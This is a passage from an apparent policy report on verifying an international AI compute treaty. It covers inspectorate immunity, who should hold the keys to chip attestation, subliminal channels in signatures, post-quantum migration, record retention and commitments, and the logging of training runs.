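| The inspectorate, on an American cloud | Nobody, if the United States recognises its immunity | The order goes to the cloud company |
| The inspectorate, on its own servers under a hosting agreement | Nobody, without a waiver | The host controls the territory |

### Is immunity enough?

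Immunity would remove the easiest way to get the data, a subpoena, which a prosecutor can draft in an afternoon and enforce by threatening a company with fines. A government would instead have to break in or recruit an insider, and would risk a scandal if it failed. Stolen records would also be harder to use openly, because the other parties would ask how the government got them. Immunity would also protect the inspectorate's staff from having to choose between their duties and a local judge's orders, which was roughly SWIFT's position in 2006.

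Intelligence agencies spy on international organisations without applying to a court in the host country. American officials reportedly intercepted Mohamed ElBaradei's phone calls when he led the IAEA. In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people on servers in Switzerland, where its archives were legally inviolable. Inviolability may make such intrusions unlawful, but the victim often cannot prove who was responsible, and a responsible state can usually claim immunity.

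The host state is the other weak point, because it supplies the electricity and network connections, issues visas to the staff and could send police into the building. A good agreement with the host can help, as a dispute in New York showed. In 1987 the US Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN. The UN objected that this would break its headquarters agreement, and in 1988 an American judge ruled that the law did not apply to the mission. The agreement held because the judge was independent and the government chose not to appeal, and an inspectorate could not count on either in every country.

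Companies may object that immunity would also protect the inspectorate from their legal claims. If an inspectorate employee leaked a chip owner's training schedule to a competitor, the owner might be unable to sue the inspectorate or obtain the records that showed what had happened. A treaty could address this by creating an independent claims tribunal and requiring the inspectorate to waive immunity in cases of deliberate leaking. The parties would have to define those cases narrowly, or governments would use them to obtain the data.

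The inspectorate could reduce its dependence on any one host by keeping encrypted copies in two countries that do not belong to the same alliance. If the world had 300 clusters of 20,000 chips, and each cluster produced about one gigabyte of reports a day, five years of records would total about 550 terabytes, which is a manageable volume. Copying that much over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about five days. A hostile host could cut the connection in minutes, so the inspectorate would have to make the second copy before a dispute began.

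## Who should hold the keys?

No single body should hold all the keys. Each chip should keep its own signing key, several governments should share control of the key that certifies chips, and new firmware should need approval from both the manufacturer and the inspectorate. Otherwise one holder could fake evidence that passed every later check. NVIDIA is close to that position today for its own chips, because it certifies them, approves their firmware and supplies the values anyone else would check them against.

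### What a dishonest key holder could do

A certificate authority vouches, with its signature, that a given key belongs to a given chip. The authority's own key is one of five that the system needs. Holding a key here means having its secret half.

| Key | What it does | What a dishonest holder could do | Best holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Signs one chip's reports | Forge that chip's reports | The chip alone |
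| Certificate authority's key | Vouches for device keys | Certify chips that do not exist | Several governments and the inspectorate, jointly |
| Firmware-signing key | Approves the software a chip will run | Make real chips report false figures | The manufacturer, with a second signature from the inspectorate |
| Report-decryption key | Opens encrypted reports | Read and leak them | The inspectorate, with a separate key for the host's copy |
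| Inspectorate's signing key | Signs commands to chips and commitments to stored records | Send false commands, or cover up altered records | The inspectorate, under outside audit |

A thief with one device key can impersonate only one chip, which hardly matters in a cluster of 20,000. The certificate authority's key is much more dangerous. A corrupt official could use it to certify 20,000 keys that exist only on an ordinary server in the owner's data centre. The server would report 20,000 idle chips while the real ones, cut off from the inspectorate, trained a banned model. The number of chips and their location would both look right, so only an outside check, such as an electricity meter, would expose the fraud.

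A company with the firmware-signing key could cheat without inventing any chips. It could approve firmware that reported only half the work done, and real chips would sign the false totals with genuine keys. Attestation would not detect this if the company also added the new firmware's fingerprint to the approved list.

The decryption key does not let its holder alter the evidence. The danger is spying, and the victims might never find out about it.

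### Evidence that a judge can use

Nuclear weapons laboratories worked on a similar problem during the Cold War. To check a ban on underground nuclear tests, each side would have to put sensors in the other's territory, and the government under suspicion would handle the readings before they were sent home. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, summed up nearly two decades of this work in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). The inspector must know that the data are real, the host must know that the messages contain only the agreed readings, and a third party must be able to judge who is right if the two disagree.

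If a sensor shares a secret key with an inspector, the inspector can use the key to check the sensor's reports but not to prove to a judge that they are genuine. Suppose the chip in Kuala Lumpur used such a key to compute a short tag for each report, and the inspectorate recomputed the tag to check it. Outsiders could not forge a report, but the inspectorate could, because it would have the same key. If it accused the owner of a banned training run, the owner could reply that the inspectorate had written the report itself. The tag would be valid whichever of them was lying, so a judge could not use it to settle the dispute.

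Simmons had described this gap a year earlier in *Authentication codes that permit arbitration*, where the victim of such a deception would know about it but could not prove it. He also devised codes that let one designated arbiter settle the matter. These codes help if both sides choose the arbiter in advance, but a treaty dispute might end up before a council of many governments.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) explains why shared keys also create a dilemma for the host. The host needs the key to check what an encrypted message contains. If it gets the key before the message leaves, it can forge messages, but if it gets the key afterwards, it is too late to keep any stolen secret in the message from leaving the country.

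With public-key signatures, only the chip holds the private key, so neither the inspectorate nor the host can forge a report. The host can use the public key to check each message before forwarding it, and a judge can check the same message years later without trusting either side.

This works only if nobody kept a copy of the chip's secret key. The 1988 paper proposed linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. For chips, the United States and China could each supply a small signing unit, and every report would carry both signatures, so a forger would need both secret keys. If one government later published its own key to disown an embarrassing report, the other government's signature would still authenticate it.

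Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor's readings were true and considered only later tampering with the data. If a meter gave a false reading, two valid signatures would show only that the reading came from that meter.

### Secrets hidden in a signature

A host that can read every word of a report may still miss a message hidden in its signature. In many signature schemes the signer picks a random number each time, so the same report can have a vast number of valid signatures. A chip could send one secret bit by choosing between two of them. Simmons showed that in a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the hidden message could be as long as the open one if the signer used it in place of the random number. The receiver would need a copy of the secret signing key to extract it, which is another reason for the chip to make its own key and never release it. A chip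 could still leak a few bits at a time by trying random numbers until the end of the signature matched part of a message.

The elliptic-curve signatures commonly used today descend from ElGamal's scheme and have the same weakness. If each signature hid 32 bytes, a cluster of 20,000 chips that each report hourly could secretly send out about 15 megabytes a day. That is far too little for a frontier model's files, but more than enough for passwords or training code.

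Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host take part in choosing the random number. Applied to a chip, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The chip picks a random number and sends the host a commitment to it.
2. The host picks a random number of its own and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip multiplies the two and uses the result to sign the report.
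4. The chip reveals its original number, and the host checks that the chip followed the rules before it forwards the report.

The chip cannot steer the result, because it had to commit before it received the host's number. The host cannot forge a report, because it never obtains the secret key. The 20,000-chip cluster would need about six such exchanges a second, a light load for one server. However, Desmedt considered the signature version less practical than a related method for one-time checks, and chip designers would have to build the signature version into the chip.

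Desmedt also noted that a sender can hide information in the timing of its messages. The host could prevent this by forwarding reports on a fixed schedule. It could not do the same for location pings, which work only if the reply leaves at once.

Sometimes the host will have good reason to remove part of a report. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a warhead-monitoring device that signs sensor data before the host reviews it. The host can redact some of the data and pass on the rest, and the inspector can still tell that what remains is authentic. A military data centre might use something similar to hide its exact firmware version. The treaty would have to list what a host may redact, because otherwise an owner could redact the usage figures.

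### NVIDIA's hold over its own chips

Every attestation from an NVIDIA chip depends on NVIDIA's root of trust, the key that anyone relying on later checks has to trust. Attestation is therefore independent of the chip's owner but not of NVIDIA, which advertises it as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified.

NVIDIA runs three services for attestation, which it defines in its licence terms for confidential computing (NVIDIA, 2026). One publishes the fingerprints of approved firmware. Another reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. The third, the Remote Attestation Service, returns the attestation verdict and is the only one customers can replace.

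| Method | Who makes the comparison | What NVIDIA still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA | Approved fingerprints, certificate status and the verdict |
| Local verifier | The customer | Approved fingerprints and certificate status, online |
| Intel Trust Authority with its local verifier | Intel's service | Approved fingerprints and certificate status |
| Trust Outpost | The customer, on its own site | A stored copy of the fingerprints and certificate status |

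NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* says that the local option still uses the company's cloud for the reference data. Intel says its own verifier replaces the call for a verdict but still gets the fingerprints and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an option for sites with no outside connection. An inspectorate could use it to check chips without telling NVIDIA which ones it was checking, but would first need an agreement with the company.

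The stored data also goes out of date. In a 2024 sample in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, a reply confirming that a certificate is good is valid for exactly one day. If NVIDIA stopped answering, perhaps because the US government ordered it to, a verifier that required fresh replies could no longer pass any chip within a day. An inspectorate could accept older replies, but it might then accept a chip whose key somebody had stolen in the meantime.

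Some of the material is easier to keep, such as the attestation certificates, which NVIDIA publishes online. An inspectorate could store these along with every list of approved fingerprints, so that NVIDIA could not change an old list unnoticed. But even a complete archive would prove only that NVIDIA had vouched for a chip, and NVIDIA could have been wrong.

NVIDIA also says in its licence terms that it may collect a GPU's "device unique identity key pair". A key pair normally includes the secret key, which would let NVIDIA sign as the chip. The wording is probably imprecise, since the design depends on the secret key staying in the hardware, but an inspectorate should get a written explanation from NVIDIA and check it.

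### An inspectorate's own certificate authority

Suppliers to nuclear inspectorates have already had to decide how an inspector can trust a key inside a device on someone else's premises. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes four generations of an electronic seal that Sandia developed for containers of nuclear material.

In the first generation, staff loaded shared secret keys into each seal by hand. This saved battery power, but the keys existed outside the seal, where a thief could copy them. In the second generation, each seal made its own key pair and sent the public key to the inspectorate over the site operator's network. The operator could intercept that message and substitute its own public key. From then on, it could rewrite and re-sign every report without the inspectorate noticing.

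Sandia's remedy was a signing authority that the inspectorate controls. The seal generates its keys in a secure place, such as the inspectorate's headquarters, and the authority signs the public key before the seal reaches the site. When the seal later sends its public key over the operator's network, it includes this signature, which the operator cannot forge.

The network that monitors the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty applies a similar idea across many countries. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for agreements with many parties, and Craft, in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, worked out how to manage the keys. According to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a security token at each station generates the key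 pair, and the station uploads the public key to a certificate authority through a portal run by the treaty's secretariat. The data centre in Vienna and the national data centres can each check the signatures, and the Vienna centre excludes data with failed signatures from event detection. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* advertised an April 2026 course to teach station operators to generate keys and install certificates.

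This is good evidence that an international body can run a certificate authority. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement would resist a cheating government, because test-ban analysts also compare each station's signal with the rest of the network, as Sandia explains. A large explosion shakes seismometers in several countries, so one false station would stand out. Inspectors could not check chips this way, because a chip's workload leaves no trace on chips in neighboring countries.

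### Checking the manufacturer's work

An inspectorate that certified NVIDIA's existing device keys would still have to trust that NVIDIA had made them honestly. Chips could instead generate a second key while people from the host government and the inspectorate watched, either at the factory or before the chips entered service. If the inspectorate's staff spent five minutes on each chip, a million chips would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 46 people. With machines that handled whole trays at once, the inspectorate would need far fewer people.

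A designer could rig the random-number generator that produces the second key so that its output looked random but was predictable to the designer. To prevent this, the host and the inspectorate could each supply a random number for the chip to mix into the key. Neither could then work out the key without knowing both the other's number and the chip's. Both would still have to trust that the chip mixed the numbers as described.

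Older chips may have no room for a second key. The inspectorate could attach a sealed signing device to the server, but the device would prove only its own identity, not that of the chips beside it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron point out more generally, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, that both the host and the monitor have to trust any equipment of this kind. The host may suspect the device of being used to spy, and the inspectorate may suspect the host of secretly opening it.

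Firmware needs a different check. With reproducible firmware, the same source code always produces exactly the same file. NVIDIA could let inspectors read the code in a guarded room and build it themselves. If the fingerprint of their file matched that of the file NVIDIA wanted to release, the inspectorate would add its signature to NVIDIA's, and chips would run only firmware with both signatures. NVIDIA could then no longer install firmware that nobody else had seen. Inspectors could still miss a flaw that someone had hidden well, and chips would remain exposed while inspectors reviewed an urgent security fix.

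None of this covers the silicon. Inspectors would have to choose some finished chips at random and take them apart to compare them with the design. If a share *p* of all chips has been altered and inspectors examine *n* of them, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If one chip in a hundred has been altered, a sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of detecting at least one. If only one in a thousand has been altered, they need about 3,000 for the same chance, which would mean destroying about $90 million worth of chips at $30,000 each. The formula also assumes that examiners recognise any alteration in the chips they sample. Coram and colleagues say that simple electronics are easier to inspect for hidden features, and AI chips are extremely complex, with tens of billions of transistors. Designers could help by putting the keys and meters in a small separate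 block, so that examiners could concentrate on it.

If the designer had put the same hidden function in every chip, any single chip would contain it. Sampling more chips would not help find it, but more time and better examiners might.

### Five holders, three signatures

An inspectorate running its own certificate authority would be as dangerous as NVIDIA running it if one director could use the key alone. A threshold scheme avoids this by splitting the key among several holders, a set number of whom must act together to sign. For example, the United States, China, Brazil, Switzerland and the inspectorate could each hold one share, with any three able to sign.

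Any three of the five holders could certify a chip, so the system would keep working if two lost their shares or walked out. Any three could also block a signature by refusing to sign. The United States and China together hold two shares, so they could neither certify a false chip by themselves nor stop the other three holders from certifying a real one.

Changing the threshold changes who can block. With *n* holders, *t* of whom must sign, it takes *n* − *t* + 1 to block.

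| Needed to sign, out of five | Needed to block | What the United States and China could do together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Sign |
| 3 | 3 | Neither sign nor block |
| 4 | 2 | Block |
| 5 | 1 | Block, and either could do so alone |

The chain of signatures in the 1988 Sandia design corresponds to the bottom row, since a forger would need every party's key. This works well for routine reports, which machines sign automatically, but poorly for decisions, because any government could block certification of a rival's chips by refusing to sign.

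The mathematics behind the usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, is simple. Three points determine a parabola, but two do not. Take the secret 7 and hide it in the curve

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x².

The five holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15, f(3) = 22, f(4) = 31 and f(5) = 42. The first three can recover the secret, which is the value of the curve at zero:

f(0) = 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.

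Two holders together learn nothing useful, because every possible secret fits some parabola through both their points. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and remainder arithmetic.

In this simple version, somebody has to assemble the key to use it, and could keep a copy. Threshold signatures remove the need to assemble the key. Each holder uses its share to make a partial signature, and any three partial signatures combine into a complete one. The holders can also create their shares jointly at the start, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

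If each of the five holders had a 1% chance a year of losing its share to a thief, and the thefts were independent, the chance of a thief getting three shares in a year would be about one in 100,000. The thefts would not be independent if all five holders used the same software. A legal order to one holder would produce only one share, which is useless on its own.

The arithmetic assumes that the holders act independently. If Brazil and Switzerland both sided with the United States, the three could sign anything. If each great power could rely on one of the smaller states, the inspectorate would decide every dispute, and both powers would put pressure on its director. Choosing the holders would therefore be at least as hard as choosing the threshold.

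The great powers might also reject a three-of-five key because, for certificates, it would remove the vetoes they have under the MIRI draft treaty. A compromise would keep the veto for political decisions, such as whether to inspect a site, and use the threshold key for technical ones, such as whether a chip is genuine.

### Issuing, changing and cancelling keys

Five holders cannot meet every time a factory finishes a chip, so they could keep the shared key offline and use it a few times a year to authorise a working key. The inspectorate would use the working key to certify individual chips. If somebody stole the working key, the holders would cancel it and authorise another.

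Device keys are harder to change because they are part of the hardware. A chip could use its permanent key only to approve a new temporary key each month, and sign its hourly reports with the temporary key. A thief who stole a temporary key could then use it for at most a month.

Encryption keys can change much more often. The fourth generation of Sandia's seal, as Coram and colleagues describe it, makes a temporary key pair and signs the public key with its permanent key. The inspectorate's computer uses that public key to send back half of a new encryption key. The two then repeat the exchange in the other direction and delete the temporary keys. An adversary who recorded all the traffic and extracted the seal's permanent key years later still could not read the recordings.

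When a key is no longer safe, the certificate authority has to revoke it. The test-ban network's revocation lists record when each certificate was valid. These dates matter because an owner who expected trouble might deliberately leak its own device key and then claim that anybody could have written its reports. That claim would fail for any report if the inspectorate had received it and sent the other parties a commitment to it before the leak.

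False revocation is also a danger, since it would make a genuine chip look smuggled. A treaty could let the inspectorate alone suspend a key for a week but require the agreement of three of the five holders to revoke it permanently.

Recovery after a leak depends on which key has gone:

- If a thief gets one device key, the inspectorate revokes it and sends someone to look at the chip.
- If a thief gets the working certificate key, the device keys are still sound. The inspectorate can take its register of chips from before the theft and sign every entry again with a new key. At 1,000 signatures a second, a million chips would take about 17 minutes. The register has to be right, so several parties should hold copies.
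- If a thief gets the firmware-signing key, recovery may be impossible from a distance. A chip often checks its firmware against a public key in permanent memory, which nobody can rewrite. Designers would have to include spare public keys from the start, along with a way to switch off the stolen one.

Anyone with physical access to a chip may also try to extract its device key. Sandia's seal destroys its keys if it detects an attempt to open it, then switches to a default key that the inspectorate recognises as a warning. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would avoid this risk, but someone would have to measure each chip's fingerprint when the chip was new and keep the list. Whoever did this could register a false chip, as a corrupt certificate authority could.

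### Chips that outlast their cryptography

A key can also fail without being stolen, if mathematicians find a way to break the method behind it. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the secret half of an elliptic-curve key from the public half. An inspectorate would have published the public halves, so an attacker could forge reports from every chip without touching any of them. The test-ban network used elliptic-curve signatures in 2014, and a sample certificate in NVIDIA's documentation uses them too.

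The US standards agency, NIST, has chosen replacements meant to resist quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that, for very large instances, solves some of these problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

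The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards are still safe for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation to break them than older attacks, which were already infeasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. The speed-up appears as each structured component of the lattice gets larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future, and does not know whether it will threaten the standards.

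On 3 December NIST (2026) said it "remains confident" in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their adoption. The day before, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, had backed the same message from the US government in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, warning that they are more likely to do harm by changing keys in a hurry. This is compatible with NIST's position, because NIST wants to hurry organisations that have not yet switched. A chip inspectorate that began with today's elliptic-curve keys would be one of these. Ryan also reports that some systems have begun to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, which are the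 jobs that matter most here.

CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that users can quickly replace any one method. NIST (2025) calls this last practice crypto agility and applies it to hardware and firmware too. Chip designers have to choose the methods for checking the first piece of firmware at the design stage, because the code that checks it is permanent and can't be updated to use a new method. That code could require two signatures from the beginning, one based on lattices and one based on hash functions, which are also used to produce fingerprints, so that an attacker would have to break both.

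Stronger signatures take up more space. An elliptic-curve signature can be as short as 64 bytes, while one from the strongest version of ML-DSA is 4,627 bytes. The larger signatures would increase the 20,000-chip cluster's reports from about one gigabyte a day to a little over three. That volume is manageable, and the inspectorate could reduce it by having each server sign one combined report for its chips, but would then have to trust the server more.

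Chips already in service could switch signing methods if their firmware allowed it. Each chip would make a new key pair, sign the new public key with its old private key and send it to the inspectorate for certification. The switch has to happen while the old method is still secure. Once that method is broken, an attacker could forge a chip's signature and submit a false key for it, and inspectors would have to visit every chip to tell which keys were real.

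An attacker who stole the power to change methods could switch chips to a weak one. Three of the five holders should therefore have to approve any change, and chips should be unable to return to a method the holders have retired. Chips that cannot change methods would need either a retirement date in the treaty or inspectors and cameras on site for as long as their owners kept them running.

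## What should be kept, in what form and for how long?

The inspectorate should keep each chip's detailed records for about 90 days and then reduce them to daily totals and cryptographic commitments. The host government should keep the detailed records for about two years, so that inspectors can investigate suspicions that arise later. These periods are a compromise, because old records would help spies as much as inspectors.

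If a whistleblower reported in November that a cluster had trained a banned model in March, inspectors could check the claim if they still had the hourly records for March. But a thief who copied five years of such records would learn how many chips every country had, roughly where they were, how fast each country was adding more, and when each large training run began.

Deleting old records protects only the history of where the chips have been. A thief who obtained a single day's records would still learn where the chips are now, whatever the retention rule. To protect the current locations as well, the inspectorate has to hold less detail about them.

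### Storage is cheap

Suppose a treaty covers 10 million chips and each sends a one-kilobyte record every hour. The volume is

10,000,000 × 24 × 1 kilobyte = 240 gigabytes a day,

or about 88 terabytes a year. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, price a 28-terabyte hard drive at about €500, so four drives costing €2,000 could hold a year of records for the whole world. If each record also carried a quantum-resistant ML-DSA signature of the largest size, the total would rise to about 490 terabytes a year, which would fit on 18 drives.

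Records of the work itself take up far more space. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100,000 chips answering users' questions could send out 1,260 petabytes of text a year in the most wasteful format. The drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds around 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

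The risk of exposing sensitive data limits how much text should be stored. Baker and colleagues point out that the stored text could include medical data or classified intelligence, and that some AI companies promise customers not to retain their data. A treaty that required companies to keep this text would override those promises.

### Keeping less than the raw data

The inspectorate can reduce a record in several ways, and each loses something that an inspector might want later.

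| Form | Example | What it hides | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily total | 6.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations by one cluster on 3 March | Busy hours and individual chips | The ability to find a chip that went silent |
| Coarse region | "Malaysia", without the ping times | The site | The raw times, which could expose a mistake by the landmark |
| Pass or fail | "Firmware approved" | The firmware version | A second look if an approved version proves to be flawed |
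| Commitment | A 32-byte fingerprint | The whole record | The whole record, until the host opens it |

What an inspectorate should keep depends on what the treaty limits. Baker and colleagues say that if a treaty caps how much computing power each party owns, inspectors need declarations of ownership and a way to find hidden clusters, but no usage data. An inspectorate for such a treaty should therefore not collect usage data.

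More detailed rules require more detailed evidence. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that totals are too coarse to catch a state that secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. It proposes capturing evidence of every piece of work a cluster does. The host would store that evidence, and the inspecting side would receive only signed fingerprints of it.

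The inspectorate should keep the readings behind every alarm and delete the readings behind a pass. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that measures the electric current a chip draws and raises an alarm if the work does not match the owner's declaration. Hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score could not distinguish them. If the inspectorate saved space by keeping only pass-or-fail results, it would know after an alarm that something differed from the declaration, but might never be able to find out what the chip had been doing.

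Software can also read the detailed data without keeping any of it. An article in Lawfare points out that human inspectors remember what they see, while programmers can write code that retains and transmits only what the job requires. It describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect the code together. They would also need proof that the machine was running the code they had inspected, which again raises the question of who holds the keys.

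### One commitment, from record to challenge

A commitment lets the host keep a record private without being able to change it later. For the chip in Kuala Lumpur, which belongs to a cluster of 20,000, it could work like this:

1. At 2 p.m. on 3 March the chip writes a record of the past hour, including its firmware version and the 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations it performed. It adds a long random number, computes a 32-byte fingerprint of the two together and signs the fingerprint.
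2. The host stores the record, the random number and the signature.
3. At midnight the host's server takes the cluster's 480,000 fingerprints for the day and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint is left. It sends this last fingerprint, called the root, to the inspectorate and the other parties.
4. In November, after the whistleblower's report, the inspectorate asks for a random selection of records from March, including this one.
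5. The host hands over what it stored, along with the 19 other fingerprints needed to recompute the root. If the result matches the root it sent in March, nobody has changed the record since.

Without the random number, the inspectorate could guess the record. If it knew everything except how busy the chip had been, recorded as a whole percentage, it would have only 101 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues found the same weakness in fingerprints of short texts. They calculate that one specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words) in less than a month.

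The treaty should also assign each hour for each registered chip a fixed place in the calculation, so that a host cannot omit an inconvenient record without leaving a detectable gap.

Inspectors need to open very few records. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreported one record in a thousand. That chance does not depend on how many records are stored, so 3,200 challenges would also be enough for the cluster's 15 million records from March. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking AI training, the company doing the training likewise publishes the roots, keeps the full files and opens only the parts that an auditor selects afterwards.

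### If the host refuses to open the record

Nobody can reconstruct records from their root. If the host fails to answer a challenge, the inspectorate can prove that a record existed, but not that it contained evidence of a violation. The host might be hiding a banned training run or a lawful military project, or it might have lost the disk that held the record.

A record that opens correctly may still be false if the chip's meter was faulty. The roots also contain nothing about chips the host never registered.

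Much of this design comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes treating a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That threat works on a company that needs its auditor's approval, but it is weaker against a government, as Iran showed when it refused to hand over its recordings.

A treaty could discourage refusal by assuming that chips with unopened records had worked at full capacity on a banned model. For the 20,000-chip cluster, one unopened day would count as 6.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, more than two-thirds of the limit in the MIRI draft. A second day would put the host over the limit. This rule would be harsh on an honest host whose disk had failed, but it would also give every host a reason to keep a backup.

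The parties would need to agree in advance how to handle a record that does not match its fingerprint. Cankaya notes that the cause could be cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software, and that treating every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification. Inspectors could then examine the suspicious site more closely, use more intrusive methods and, in an extreme case, demand that the host switch off its clusters during the investigation.

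Zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of the honest reasons for refusing, because they convince an auditor that a statement about a secret record is true without revealing the record. A host could use one to show that its committed hourly figures for March added up to less than the limit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) attempts the harder task of proving how well a secret model performs on a given set of texts. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the resources required for such a proof need not grow with the number of training steps. A host could still decline to give the proof, but it could no longer cite trade secrets as the reason.

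### Shavit's log of training runs

Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to find out, months later, what a chip had helped to train. At random moments, the firmware would interrupt the chip's work and copy the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from its memory to the owner's storage. It would then compute a fingerprint of the copy and either store the fingerprint on the chip or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trusted. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand.

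The owner would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript behind each one. They would repeat short stretches of the training in a cluster that both sides trusted, to check whether the training described in the transcript produced those weights. The inspectors would learn whether the run broke the rules without seeing the owner's data.

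Detecting large runs would take a manageable number of inspections. Shavit assumes that each chip saves one copy every ten days on average, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. If the limit is about 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a run reaches twice that, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s. For 10 million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimates 232,000 examinations a year, which would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has.

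The logs cannot be both rare and short-lived. If a chip saves *f* copies a day on average and keeps the fingerprints for *t* days, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − e<sup>−*ft*</sup>.

At one copy every ten days, the chance is 95% with 30 days of logs but only 50% with seven. A treaty with shorter retention would need more frequent copies, and each copy briefly stops the chip and perhaps the rest of the cluster.

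Shavit did not solve the hardest problem, which is proving that a transcript is genuine. Other researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods of proving this. Firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit's proposal would exempt some chips from logging at first.

### What later work has built

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working system built for a similar purpose, to help scientists check one another's claims about how they trained a model. For every training step, the software adds a signed entry to a chain that nobody can edit without breaking it. It then repeats about 1% of the steps to check them. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the largest model, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The system almost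 always detected undeclared training data when there was enough to corrupt the model.

This is good evidence that continuous logging is practical for small models. It is much weaker evidence that logging would work under a treaty, because frontier models are hundreds of times larger and the system relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter this program, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is a government. The log also covers only the run that the trainer chose to record.

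In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published a design for much larger models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The trainer would commit to its data, starting weights and method in advance, and auditors would demand zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen training steps. The researchers expect the design to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and think a proof of concept would take about 36 months.

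Full records quickly become unwieldy under their design. One copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so the weights from 100 steps need 81 terabytes, nearly as much as a year of hourly records from 10 million chips. Each step takes seconds, so 100 steps may cover only minutes of training. To let auditors check any part of the run, the trainer would have to keep everything or be able to recompute it exactly from occasional copies.

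Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit at the edge of a data centre and fingerprint everything that goes in or out. The auditor would receive only the fingerprints, and the owner would store the originals for as long as the agreement required. Nobody has built one yet. Even complete records could miss a theft, since an owner might hide data in small random variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

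### Attacks on inspectorates

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the email addresses of experts who had worked with the IAEA and demanded an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme. The IAEA told the Associated Press (2012) that the information came from an old server it had shut down some time earlier. Nobody had wiped the machine, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012).

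The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said he was confident that the hackers had taken no safeguards information, meaning data from inspections (The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didnt steal sensitive nuclear information*). The hackers later said they had confidential material too. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert quoted in The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*, thought the stolen data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The known damage was therefore small, but the hackers had taken data that the IAEA no longer used and could have destroyed.

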